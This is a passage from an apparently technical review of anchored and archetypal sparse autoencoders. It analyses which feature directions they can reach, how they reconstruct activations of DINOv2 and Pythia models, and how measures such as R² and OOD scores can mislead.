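Fel and colleagues' main claim is that anchoring makes dictionaries much more reproducible, and that relaxing the anchoring slightly brings reconstruction back to the level of a free TopK autoencoder. They also report that anchored atoms match a classifier's class directions more closely and separate the objects in collages more accurately. In their blog post *Archetypal SAEs*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) call RA-SAE the "clear winner" for combining these advantages.

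These claims need different kinds of evidence. Good reconstruction by RA-SAE doesn't show that the strict hull is sufficient, so the effect of δ has to be measured separately. Runs that share the same centroids and start with W as the identity begin with identical atoms, so a fair test of reproducibility needs runs that start from different dictionaries. Similarity to a classifier's directions is encouraging, but testing whether a network uses a feature requires changing the feature and observing the output. D = WC guarantees that atoms stay in the hull and that the dictionary's rank can't exceed the data's rank, but that doesn't settle any of these questions.

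Fel and colleagues also give examples of RA-SAE atoms from DINOv2. One atom was active on the shadows of dogs, another on barbers but not their customers, and another along the edges of petals. There were separate atoms for rabbits' ears, faces and paws. These are a small selection from 16,000 atoms, and we can't tell from them how many of the others are equally clear.

### Use on language models

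Fel and colleagues tested A-SAE only on image models, though they expect it to be useful for language models too. Brzozowski and Chung later tried it on layer 6 of Pythia-160m, where d = 768. In their main run, they trained 4,096 atoms on 50 million tokens, with K = 20 and δ = 1. They centred the activations and computed 4,096 centroids from 500,000 tokens, or about 122 tokens per centroid. The image experiments used eight times as many centroids, so A-SAE may have been at a disadvantage here. Brzozowski and Chung dispute the claim about reproducibility, but they accept that building atoms from representative data may help with visualising features and controlling their size.

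Anchoring may also make an SAE more likely to merge related features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, model a family of K related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear. Each concept's direction is a shared "fruit" direction plus α times a direction of its own. Suppose k of the concepts are present and each active atom costs λ. Separate atoms cost λk in total, while a single "fruit" atom costs λ plus an error of α²k. The single atom is at least as cheap when

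λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

For anchored atoms, Zhang and colleagues multiply this threshold by 1 − k/K. With K = 10 concepts, k = 3 of them present and α = 1, the threshold falls from 1.5 to 1.05. They reason that an average of samples can't isolate one concept, so separate atoms also have some error. They call this argument a heuristic but report that tests on artificial data confirmed the shift.

The heuristic is too pessimistic if the reference points include pure samples, which contain only one concept. In the artificial data, each concept is present with probability 0.3, independently of the others, so with ten concepts about 12% of samples are pure. An anchored atom could copy such a sample. But K-means might average it with other samples, so the choice of C could determine whether related features merge.

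In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed use a related method for language models that builds a dictionary directly from sampled activations, without averaging them. They report that this takes 1% of the time needed to train an SAE. The method uses matching pursuit to reconstruct activations from the current dictionary, and adds those with an error above a threshold as new atoms. A rare activation that the dictionary reconstructs badly can therefore become an atom, whereas k-means would probably lose it in an average. But a badly reconstructed activation may also just be an unusual mixture of common features, and copying it doesn't separate those features.

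## Which directions features built from samples can and cannot reach

An anchored atom can isolate a feature only if some average of activations points along that feature. Fel and colleagues see this limit on where atoms can point as an advantage, and write that it "precludes the emergence of pathological or out-of-sample directions". But a direction can be outside the activations' span, cone or convex hull, and anchoring has a different effect in each case.

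Suppose a layer has three neurons, the third of which is always zero, and represents two features that point along the other two. Leaving out the third coordinate, the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the sample contains four activations:

(2, 1), (1, 2), (4, 2), (2, 4)

The direction of the third neuron is outside the span of these activations. Every average of them has a third coordinate of zero, so no anchored atom can point in that direction.

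The true feature direction (1, 0) is in the span but outside the cone, which is the wedge between (2, 1) and (1, 2), so no anchored atom can point along it. The closest anchored atom points along (2, 1), 26.6 degrees away.

The point (1, 1) is in the cone but outside the hull, because the coordinates of every average add up to at least 3. An anchored atom at (1.5, 1.5) has the same direction, and a code of 2/3 scales it to (1, 1). Anchoring limits only the atom's length, and in methods such as A-SAE, codes can have any size, so they can compensate by rescaling the atom. Length still matters in archetypal analysis, where the codes sum to one, and under a penalty on code size, because shorter atoms need larger codes.

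### Outside the span

A free atom can point outside the span, but the reconstruction error teaches it nothing there. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the dictionary is

−2Zᵀ(A − ZD)

Let u be a vector of length one that is perpendicular to every activation, so Au = 0. The gradient's component along u is then

2ZᵀZDu

The activations now matter only through their influence on the codes. Du lists each atom's component along u. Gradient descent keeps these components at zero if they all start there, and generally shrinks them otherwise. For example, if a single atom has a code of 1 on each of ten activations, a step of size 0.01 multiplies its component by 1 − 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.8.

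Some components survive but contain no information about the network. An atom that is never active keeps its random initial component, and two atoms that always appear in equal amounts can keep components of 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel in every reconstruction.

Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam, the usual optimiser, can move an atom out of the span of the activations, because it divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size. For example, if all activations lie along (2, 1), the gradient does too, but Adam's first step changes both coordinates by the same amount, so it isn't along that line. Later gradients tend to pull the atom back. Many SAEs also rescale each atom to length one after every step. Rescaling can't move an atom out of the span, but if the step shrank the atom's component outside the span, rescaling can partly restore it.

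With hundreds of millions of activations, small variations usually fill every dimension, so no direction is strictly outside the span, but a looser version of the problem does occur. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that attention layer outputs mostly occupy a low-dimensional "active subspace", and that atoms that start outside it tend to remain unused. Starting the atoms inside the subspace left fewer unused, but many remained in the largest dictionaries. Combining this with SparseAdam, a variant of Adam that updates only the entries with a gradient, brought the unused share below 1%.

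Anchored atoms always stay inside the span of the sampled activations. A good starting point largely keeps free atoms from leaving the span too, while still letting them point anywhere within it. The span depends on the sample. A direction that no English sentence produces may be common in French text, so its absence from one data set doesn't mean that the network never uses it.

### What centring changes

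The cone and the span of centred activations are the same set, so anchoring rules out no direction in the span. Some atoms may be short because they are averages of activations.

Because the mean gives every activation the same positive weight, 1/n, it always lies in the relative interior of the convex hull. This means that, within the flat space the data occupy, the mean is inside the hull rather than on its boundary. Centring the data moves the mean to the origin, so a short enough step from the origin in any direction in the span of the centred data stays within the hull.

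Any vector v in the span is a sum of centred activations with positive weights. Dividing these weights by their total, S, gives an anchored atom at v/S, which points exactly along v but is short if S is large.

In the example, the mean is (2.25, 2.25) and the centred activations are

(−0.25, −1.25), (−1.25, −0.25), (1.75, −0.25), (−0.25, 1.75)

Feature 1 is now within reach:

(1.5, 0) = 0.875 (1.75, −0.25) + 0.125 (−0.25, 1.75)

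Before centring, the same weights give (3.75, 2.25), which is 31 degrees from feature 1. Subtracting the mean removes the part that this weighted average shares with the rest of the data. An anchored atom of centred data is therefore the difference between a weighted average of some activations and the overall mean. As a result, activations with large weights in the atom's row of W can contain features that the atom lacks. Here, the activation with most of the weight is (4, 2), which contains a fair amount of feature 2, although the atom contains none.

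The conclusion also holds for k-means centroids of the activations. The average of the centroids, weighted by cluster size, equals the overall mean. If that mean is zero, the origin is also in the relative interior of the centroids' hull. The 32,000 centroids Fel and colleagues used can then reach every direction in their own span, though perhaps with shorter atoms than the full data would allow.

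The cone can fill the span even without centring. Uncentred data give a cone smaller than the span exactly when they all lie on one side of some plane through the origin, meaning that some direction has an inner product that is zero or positive with every activation and positive with at least one. In a ReLU layer's outputs, any neuron that is ever active provides such a direction. A large mean can have the same effect. Suppose every activation has a component of at least 10 along the mean and at most 1 along some feature perpendicular to it. Any average of these activations is within the same limits, so every anchored atom is at least 84 degrees away from that feature.

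Brzozowski and Chung measured how strongly the mean affects real centroids. The average cosine similarity between two centroids was 0.298 for DINOv2 and 0.362 for Pythia-160m before centring, and about zero for both afterwards. Since the public A-SAE code leaves out centring, it may not reach every direction that the published method can.

A researcher can check whether a direction v is in the cone by minimising ||v − wC||² over nonnegative weights w, where the rows of C are the reference points. If the minimum is zero, v is in the cone. Otherwise, if wC is nonzero at the minimum, it points in the nearest direction that an anchored atom can take.

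### Reachable does not mean found

Suppose the four centred activations are the reference points of an A-SAE with four atoms, and each code may use one atom. The atoms start at the reference points, so every activation coincides with an atom. Once the encoder has learned to match each activation to its atom, the error and the gradient for W are both zero. The direction (1, 0) is reachable, but training never moves an atom there.

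Sparsity favours the mixtures in this example even if the decoder has an offset that undoes the centring. The activations (2, 1) and (4, 2) lie on one ray from the original zero point, and (1, 2) and (2, 4) lie on another. Two mixed atoms along these rays can reconstruct each activation with one code entry, whereas the true features need two entries. A free dictionary with the same offset would also do best by learning the mixtures, so anchoring isn't what prevents the separation here.

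### What the propositions establish

Fel and colleagues prove that every atom of an anchored dictionary lies in the convex hull of the data, and that non-negative codes keep every reconstruction in the cone generated by the data (Proposition E.1). For standardised data, this cone is their whole span, so anchoring rules out only directions outside the span. The claim that anchoring precludes out-of-sample directions is stronger for uncentred data, but the excluded directions can then include true features.

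By the same proposition, a smaller set of reference points loses nothing if it contains the extreme points of the data. Perfect reconstruction doesn't require those points when the data are centred and codes can be any size, although Fel and colleagues say it does. Enough short atoms pointing in different directions can then rebuild any activation in the span exactly, as long as the limit on active atoms allows it.

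Proposition E.2 limits the distance between two anchored dictionaries. If both come from the same data, the limit is 2√k||A||, where ||A|| is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. Every pair of anchored dictionaries already satisfies this limit, so it doesn't exclude any direction. Proposition E.3 limits the dictionary's rank to that of the data. If the activations fill all d dimensions, this doesn't rule anything out either, because even a free dictionary with d coordinates can't have rank above d.

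### When pure samples identify the features

An anchored atom can match a true feature only if the data contain enough information to tell true features from mixtures. The simplest case is a data set with a pure sample of each feature. Adding (3, 0) and (0, 3) to the four original activations widens the cone to the whole non-negative quadrant. Its edges now point along the true features, so an anchored atom can match either one without centring.

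*Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2020) describes separable NMF as "finding the atoms" among the data points. General NMF is NP-hard, but *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the separable case. According to *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017), the task reduces to finding the corners of the data's convex hull. This requires the codes to sum to one, which rescaling can arrange for non-negative data. Noise makes the corners harder to find. In satellite imaging, separability means that every material completely fills at least one pixel.

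David Donoho and Victoria Stodden introduced the separability condition in 2003. According to *A Provably Correct and Robust Algorithm for Convolutive Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2019), they showed that NMF has a unique solution if the atoms are among the data points and the codes meet additional sparsity conditions. Having the atoms among the data points doesn't always guarantee uniqueness by itself, and the standard result also requires the atoms to be linearly independent.

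Pure samples are probably too rare for large dictionaries. At the earlier estimate of one in 24 million, a data set of 250 million activations would have around ten pure samples for a dictionary of thousands of features.

### Features that are sometimes absent

A weaker condition requires that features are sometimes absent, but not that they ever occur alone. Vu Thanh (2024), in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations*, explains it geometrically. For k features, consider all non-negative codes z that satisfy

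z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ ≥ √(k − 1) ||z||

where ||z|| is the length of z. The observed codes are "sufficiently scattered" if their cone contains this whole region and they also meet a mild technical condition. For this, each feature must be absent from at least k − 1 activations.

With three features and codes that sum to one, all possible codes form a triangle whose corners are the codes of pure samples, which contain only one feature. The observed codes have to surround the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, but they don't have to reach the corners. Suppose every activation contains exactly two of the three features, one three times as strong as the other. The six possible codes then form a hexagon around the circle, so they meet the condition even though no sample is pure.

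If the ratio is only two to one, all six sides of the hexagon touch the circle. A second triangle of the same size, pointing the other way, also encloses the data. Its corners are mixtures such as (2f₁ + 2f₂ − f₃)/3, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the true features. Both triangles reconstruct every activation exactly, so we can't tell from the data which is correct. For two features, the condition is no weaker than requiring pure samples, because removing one feature leaves only the other.

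Sufficient scattering needs to be combined with a rule for choosing among dictionaries, because any triangle that encloses the true one also fits the data. Minimum-volume factorisation chooses the smallest:

minimise det(DDᵀ), where A = ZD and every row of Z is non-negative and sums to one

The determinant is proportional to the square of the volume enclosed by the atoms and the origin. Vu Thanh cites a theorem that solving this problem recovers the true atoms, apart from their order, if the codes are sufficiently scattered and the number of atoms equals the rank of the data. In the three-feature example, when the ratio is below two to one, the wrong triangle is smaller than the true one, so minimising the volume selects the wrong triangle. Real data also contain noise, so practical versions minimise the squared error plus a weighted volume term, and the weight is difficult to choose.

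This method requires the codes to be convex weights but doesn't anchor the atoms to data points. The atoms usually lie outside the convex hull of the data, and the volume term pulls them inwards.

### Letting archetypes leave the hull

Archetypal analysis has trouble with data that lack pure samples, because its archetypes can't leave the hull. Javadi and Montanari (2017), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis*, call this constraint "too strict" for applications. They replace it with a penalty and minimise

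Σ (squared distance from activation i to the hull of the atoms) + λ Σ (squared distance from atom j to the hull of the activations)

The first sum pushes the atoms outwards until they enclose the data, and the second pulls them back. The method becomes archetypal analysis as λ grows without limit, and selects the enclosing dictionary closest to the data as λ approaches zero.

Javadi and Montanari generated 250 mixtures from the infrared spectra of caffeine, sucrose, lactose and trioctanoin, each containing at least two of the substances. Standard NMF fitted the mixtures almost perfectly but got the spectra of the pure substances wrong. An algorithm that assumes the data include pure samples was also inaccurate. In another test, with 500 points in two dimensions and three true archetypes, archetypal analysis improved only slightly on the pure-sample method. Setting λ to 0.0166 let the archetypes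 leave the convex hull of the data and brought them much closer to the true ones.

Their guarantee requires that the true archetypes are closer to the data than any other set that encloses them. A number α, between 0 and 1, measures how clearly they win, and it equals 1 when there are pure samples. For r archetypes, the noise in each data point must be at most

αμ / (30 r^1.5)

where μ is the radius of a ball that fits inside the noise-free hull. With 768 archetypes, the noise can be no more than about μ/640,000 even if α is 1. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee anything for realistic dictionaries, although the method may still work on them.

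RA-SAE also lets atoms leave the hull, but it doesn't push them outward in the same way. Its codes can have any size, so the atoms only have to enclose the directions of the activations, not the activations themselves.

Superposition is a more basic problem, because the uniqueness theorem for minimum volume and Javadi and Montanari's guarantee don't cover dictionaries with many more atoms than dimensions. In the earlier example, the cone generated by three features evenly spaced around a circle is the whole plane. It has no edges, so even an exact pure sample of each feature couldn't be identified as one.

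### Features that always occur together

Two features can appear in every activation and still be distinguishable if their amounts vary separately. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, study an autoencoder that reconstructs its input exactly, has non-negative codes, and allows an offset in both the encoder and the decoder. It minimises the squares of its codes and weights. They derive a necessary and sufficient condition for the codes to recover the true features, apart from constant shifts and scaling. The theorem assumes fewer features than dimensions.

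The condition is that the convex hull of the centred feature amounts must contain a particular ellipse and touch it, if at all, only along the feature axes. When the feature directions are perpendicular and have length one, the ellipse is the set of points x with xᵀF⁻¹x = 1. The diagonal entries of F are the squared distances from each feature's mean to its lowest or highest value, whichever is nearer. The other entries are the covariances with their signs reversed.

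Suppose two features each take the value 1 or 3, independently. The activations are (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3), and their mean is (2, 2). After centring, they are the corners of a square with sides of length 2. The ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square and touches it only on the axes. The autoencoder therefore recovers both features, even though both are always present.

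Anchored atoms can also reach these features after centring. The average of (3, 1) and (3, 3) is (3, 2), and subtracting the mean, (2, 2), gives (1, 0). Without centring, the closest atom is (3, 1), which is 18.4 degrees from (1, 0).

The four activations from the start of the section fail the test. Along the diagonal, the ellipse extends 1.27 from the mean, but the hull only 1.06. The sample lacks activations in which both features are especially weak or especially strong, so the optimal autoencoder mixes the features. Centring makes (1, 0) reachable for an anchored atom, but Dorrell and colleagues' condition shows that this objective won't select it.

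Suppose that every image in a sample shows grass, and half also show a dog. If we write the amount of dog first and the amount of grass second, the activations are (0, 1) and (1, 1). Without centring, the direction for "dog", (1, 0), is 45 degrees from the nearest anchored atom. After centring, the activations are (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), and the second points exactly in the "dog" direction. All of this atom's weight comes from images of dogs on grass, so a researcher who looked only at those images could easily misname it. Centring also removes "grass" from the span, because the amount of grass never varies.

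If dogs and grass always occur in the same ratio, all the activations lie on one line. Centring doesn't help, because no activation shows how either feature varies without the other. A free atom could point at "dog" by chance, but the data would provide no evidence for choosing that direction.

### How far δ lets an atom turn

RA-SAE can reach some directions outside the cone because its offset can turn an atom of length r by up to arcsin(δ/r). The turn is largest when the line from the origin to the moved atom is tangent to the ball of radius δ around the atom's original position.

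In the uncentred example, an offset of (0, −1) moves the atom at (2, 1) to (2, 0), which lies along feature 1. This requires δ = 1, which allows a rotation of arcsin(1/√5) ≈ 26.6 degrees, the angle between the atom and feature 1. An atom at (4, 2) points in the same direction but is twice as long, so the same rotation requires δ = 2.

Short atoms can turn much further. If m perpendicular activations each have length 27.7, which is typical of standardised DINOv2 activations, the atom that averages them has length 27.7/√m. The table shows how far this atom can turn.

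| Activations averaged | Atom length | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7 | 0.02° | 0.2° | 2.1° |
| 25 | 5.5 | 0.1° | 1.0° | 10.4° |
| 100 | 2.8 | 0.2° | 2.1° | 21.2° |
| 400 | 1.4 | 0.4° | 4.1° | 46.2° |

Atoms that isolate one direction are likely to be among the short ones. Suppose standardised activations followed a normal distribution with equal spread in all 768 dimensions. Averaging the 1% of activations with the largest component along some direction would give an atom of length about 2.7 in that direction, because the other components would nearly cancel. With δ = 1, this atom could turn by 22 degrees.

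These angles are limits and don't show where training moves the atoms. In Fel and colleagues' tests, a larger δ didn't always bring atoms closer to a classifier's directions.

### What closeness to the data measures

Fel and colleagues measure how far atoms are from real activations with an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. For each atom, they find the activation with the highest cosine similarity. They average these similarities over the dictionary and subtract the result from 1:

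OOD = 1 − (1/k) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(dⱼ, aᵢ)

A score of zero means that every atom points in the same direction as some activation. In the DINOv2 comparison mentioned earlier, RA-SAE scored 0.060, convex NMF 0.087, a free autoencoder with an ordinary sparsity penalty 0.451, and the free TopK autoencoder 0.551. The average best similarity was therefore 0.94 for RA-SAE and 0.449 for TopK. For a single atom, these similarities would correspond to angles of about 20 and 63 degrees.

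RA-SAE scored slightly better than convex NMF, even though RA-SAE's atoms can leave the hull. This is probably because they start at centroids, which are averages of similar activations. A convex NMF atom can combine very different activations, and such a combination can score badly even though it is in the hull. For example, the equal average of m perpendicular activations has a cosine of 1/√m with each of them. If no other activation is closer, its score is 1 − 1/√m, which is 0.55 for five activations and 0.90 for 100.

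Proposition E.4 bounds the atom's score in this situation. If all activations have length one and those used in an atom are perpendicular to each other, then 1 minus the atom's largest weight in W is an upper bound on its score. The main text of Fel and colleagues' paper describes the score as "lower-bounded", but the proof gives an upper bound. For an equal average of 100 activations, the bound is 0.99, which is almost no guarantee. The bound is useful only when one activation dominates the average.

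Preprocessing also affects the score. Suppose 100 activations of length one all have a cosine similarity of 0.298 with each other, the average that Brzozowski and Chung found for DINOv2's uncentred centroids. The cosine between their average and each activation is

√((1 + 99 × 0.298)/100) ≈ 0.55

The score is then at most 0.45, compared with 0.90 for perpendicular activations. A shared mean can therefore make anchored atoms look close to the data, even when the activations they combine have little else in common. Scaling each coordinate by its standard deviation changes the angles too, so scores are comparable only if the preprocessing is the same.

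Mixtures can get better (lower) scores than true features. In the original example, an atom along (2, 1) scores 0 because it copies an activation, while an atom along the true feature (1, 0) scores 0.106 because its cosine with the nearest activation is 0.894. The gap can be far larger in a real layer. If every activation is an equal mixture of 20 perpendicular features, a dictionary with exactly the right directions scores 0.78. With five features per activation, its score is 0.55, almost the same as the TopK autoencoder's.

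A low score is evidence that the network produces activations in roughly the atom's direction, so the atom is unlikely to be just a remnant of its random initialization. A low score doesn't show that the atom represents a single feature or that later layers use it.

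## How much of the activations each method reconstructs

The best anchored dictionary can't fit the data better than the best free one, but the difference may be too small to matter. Researchers usually measure fit with R², the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains:

R² = 1 − ||A − Â||² / ||A − Ā||²

Here Â is the reconstruction, and every row of Ā is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting the mean every time scores 0. In the earlier example with six activations and two atoms, the squared distances from the mean add up to 38. K-means leaves an error of 5.33, so its R² is 0.86. Archetypal analysis scores 0.89 and convex NMF scores 1.

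Some researchers don't subtract the mean and divide the error by the activations' squared lengths, which gives higher scores. K-means would then score 0.91 on the same six points. If the mean has length 10 and the average squared distance from it is 1, predicting the mean for every activation would score 0.99. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several language models, uses an uncentred error during training but the centred R² for evaluation.

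R² also depends on how many atoms each activation may use. Any 768 linearly independent atoms can reconstruct DINOv2's activations perfectly if all of them are available and codes can have either sign, so a fair comparison gives every method the same number of active atoms. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test for an SAE that carries codes over from earlier tokens and so has more non-zero entries than usual. The researchers kept only the K largest codes for each method and set the rest to zero. Their SAE still reconstructed as well as standard ones, but TFA, a method that relies on a dense code, lost much of its reconstruction quality.

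### Results on DINOv2

Fel and colleagues compared six methods on DINOv2, using 2,000 atoms and codes in which 90% of the entries were zero:

| Method | Atoms | R² |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU SAE | free | 0.899 |
| TopK SAE | free | 0.895 |
| RA-SAE | within δ of the hull | 0.893 |
| SAE with an ordinary sparsity penalty | free | 0.839 |
| Semi-NMF | free | 0.674 |
| Convex NMF | anchored | 0.555 |

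RA-SAE scored only 0.2 percentage points below the TopK autoencoder it is based on, while convex NMF scored 34 points below it. Anchoring can't be the whole reason for convex NMF's low score, because semi-NMF has free atoms and still scored 22 points below TopK. Semi-NMF allows any non-negative codes, so it could have used the TopK autoencoder's atoms and codes. It would have lacked only the autoencoder's offset, which matters little for standardised data. Semi-NMF's low score probably comes from the gradient descent and sparsity penalty that Fel and colleagues used to train both NMF methods.

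The 12-point difference between the two NMF methods is better evidence of how much anchoring reduces reconstruction. It may still overestimate the reduction, because the penalty is larger for short atoms, which need larger codes.

The table doesn't include A-SAE without relaxation. Fel and colleagues tested the effect of δ separately and report that relaxing the constraint brought reconstruction up to the level of the free TopK autoencoder, and that 32,000 centroids were enough for a comparable error. So on DINOv2, with about 200 active atoms per activation, relaxed anchoring barely worsens reconstruction. Having so many active atoms may help, because some can correct the errors of others, so anchoring could worsen reconstruction more with only 20.

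### A larger gap on a language model

Brzozowski and Chung found that anchoring reduced R². They trained SAEs on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits and on Pythia-160m layer 6 activations from WikiText-103 text. These runs lasted 20 epochs and were separate from their run on 50 million tokens.

| Dictionary | DINOv2 | Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|
| Free atoms, random start | 0.573 | 0.937 |
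| Free atoms, started at centroids | 0.570 | 0.914 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.542 | 0.758 |

On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE scored 3.1 points below the free SAE with a random start. On Pythia, it left 24.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.3% for the free SAE. Judging by the middle row, starting at the centroids lowered the score on Pythia by 2.3 points, and constraining the atoms during training lowered it by another 15.6.

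### Possible reasons for the conflict

The two studies of DINOv2 also differ on the free TopK autoencoder, which explained 89.5% of the variance in one and 57.3% in the other. Fel and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet for 50 epochs, whereas Brzozowski and Chung trained on one image class for fewer than 25. An archetypal SAE may need longer training because it has to learn thousands of weights for each atom. Brzozowski and Chung didn't tune their settings and acknowledge that the constraint might do better with different ones.

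The same δ can also be a much stricter limit on one model than on another, because it lets long atoms change direction less than short ones. Fel and colleagues report standardising their activations, but Brzozowski and Chung only centred theirs, so the lengths of their atoms depend on the model.

Using too few centroids could also make reconstruction worse, and Brzozowski and Chung used far fewer in their longer Pythia run than Fel and colleagues did for images. Text contains many rare words and contexts that a small set of centroids would average away, which might explain why the gap was larger on Pythia.

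Another possible explanation comes from a heuristic by Zhang and colleagues, in which anchored atoms mix related concepts. When k of K such concepts are present, separate anchored atoms leave an error of α²k²/K, where free atoms would leave none. For K = 10, k = 3 and α = 1, the error is 0.9, or 7.5% of the activation's squared length. They also mention that an archetypal SAE "collapsed" on Pythia activations, but this is weak evidence from one model.

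Their explanation assumes that no anchored atom can point along a single concept. This is doubtful for Brzozowski and Chung's experiments, because they centred the activations, which lets anchored atoms point in any direction in the centroids' span. TopK also doesn't penalise large codes. So if the centroids span the whole space, we can shrink every atom of a free dictionary until it fits inside the centroids' hull, enlarge the codes to compensate, and get exactly the same reconstruction. The best possible R² is then the same for free and anchored atoms, so the gap must come from training.

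Short atoms could make training harder. To contribute a vector of length 10, an atom of length 0.5 needs a code of 20, so moving the atom by 0.05 changes the reconstruction by 1. An atom of length 5 needs a code of only 2, and the same movement changes the reconstruction by 0.1. The encoder also has to learn much larger outputs for short atoms. This is an inference from the geometry that neither study tested. One test would be to measure how far each atom in the free dictionary trained on Pythia has to shrink to fit inside the hull. If most atoms have to become very short, their length is a plausible cause.

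### How much clustering explains

K-means is a useful baseline because it rebuilds each activation from a single anchored atom. In an informal experiment on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a language model with d = 512, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explained between 72% and 87% of the variance. SAEs with the same numbers of atoms often explained more than 90%, but they used many atoms for each activation. Applying PCA before clustering did about as well as standard SAEs. The researcher first reported up to 90% for k-means, then corrected the figures after readers questioned the formula for explained variance.

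A reader who tried the same comparison on GPT-2 explained about 87% of the variance using k-means with 3,072 clusters and about 95% using an SAE with K = 32. Neither experiment was peer reviewed, but both suggest that one anchored atom per activation can explain most of the variance.

This makes the archetypal SAE's 75.8% on Pythia-160m look low, although the models and texts differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an SAE that starts with k-means centroids as its atoms and can combine several of them should normally do at least as well as k-means. If it doesn't, a training problem seems more likely than a lack of suitable anchored atoms.

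The clustering results also weaken a common argument for SAEs, that a good reconstruction from few atoms shows that activations are sums of sparse features. K-means scores highly without adding features together. Its scores do show that the activations are far from evenly spread. If they followed a normal distribution with equal variance in all 512 dimensions, 16,384 clusters could explain at most about 4% of the variance in new data. But the unevenness could come from clusters, or from a few directions having most of the variance, and neither requires sparse features.

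### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues found that as the number of atoms grows, the error falls towards a constant above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this remaining error in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs and about 247,000 activations.

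They subtracted the SAE's reconstruction from each activation to get an error vector, then looked for the linear map that best predicts this vector from the activation. If an SAE has no atom for some feature, for example, the feature's whole contribution ends up in the error, and a linear map can often recover it from the activation.

The best linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. Engels and colleagues call the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, dictionaries with more atoms had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant for a fixed number of active atoms. In other layers, the nonlinear error seemed to fall slightly. Large and small SAEs reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

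The nonlinear error may not consist of missing features at all. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each kind of error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its atoms were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. Both differences are fairly small, but both support this possibility.

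Engels and colleagues also tried a better encoder. They kept the dictionaries fixed and used gradient pursuit, which searches for a good code for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. If that error isn't a sparse sum of fixed directions, choosing between free and anchored atoms won't reduce it.

### Concepts that are rare in the training data

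An SAE can also miss a concept because the concept is rare in its training data. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs with free atoms on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They used the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, for one and LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, for the other. Both SAEs had 32,768 atoms and were trained on 400 million tokens.

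| Training data | Test data | Average active atoms | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 0.812 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 0.754 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.808 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 0.742 |

Each SAE was trained on either chat or web text. On the other kind of text, it explained about 6 points less variance than the SAE trained on that kind, even though it used more atoms.

The researchers then tested a direction that matters for safety, the "refusal direction", which is the mean activation for 64 harmful instructions minus the mean for 64 harmless ones. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 atoms to approximate this direction better than a single atom from the chat SAE did. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE to learn an atom for them, although harmful text in general is more common.

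Their results suggest that the training data mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations (from before chat training) on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. They used only one small model and trained one SAE for each combination of data and model version, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

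Anchored atoms probably have the same problem, because their reference points also come from a data set, and k-means can average away rare activations. Adding activations for a concept such as refusal to the reference points might help, but a researcher has to know about the concept beforehand, and training may still give it little weight.

### High R² with the wrong features

Overall R² barely changes when a method misses a rare concept. Suppose a feature occurs in one in 10,000 activations and accounts for a tenth of the variance in those activations. Leaving it out lowers R² by about 0.00001, far less than the differences between methods.

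Common features can be wrong too, because mixtures may reconstruct the data as well as the true features do, as in the earlier example with two features and four activations.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known features. It counted a feature as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK, a version of TopK that lets the number of active atoms vary between activations, reconstructed the data well but recovered only three features, while ordinary TopK recovered 99.9%. In a harder test, where some features were much more frequent than others, TopK recovered 43% and the three other types of SAE recovered 7 to 9%, almost only the most frequent ones.

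Increasing the size of an SAE can also improve reconstruction while making individual features less reliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that some features of TopK autoencoders stop being active when someone paraphrases a text. This happens mostly to rare features whose codes are close to the cut-off for the K largest. Another atom may activate instead and keep R² high, but a researcher who relies on the original feature would miss the concept.

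R² also weights every direction in activation space equally, although some may affect the network's output much more than others. Researchers therefore often put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. They usually report the loss recovered, which is the share of the loss increase from removing the activation that the reconstruction avoids. This share depends heavily on what replaces the removed activation. *SharedSAE* uses the mean, while Kissane and colleagues used zeros. Their figures imply that using zeros raises the loss by about 10, so the chat SAE's reconstruction recovers 96% on chat data even though it raises the loss by 0.39.

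## Whether tying features to data makes them reproducible

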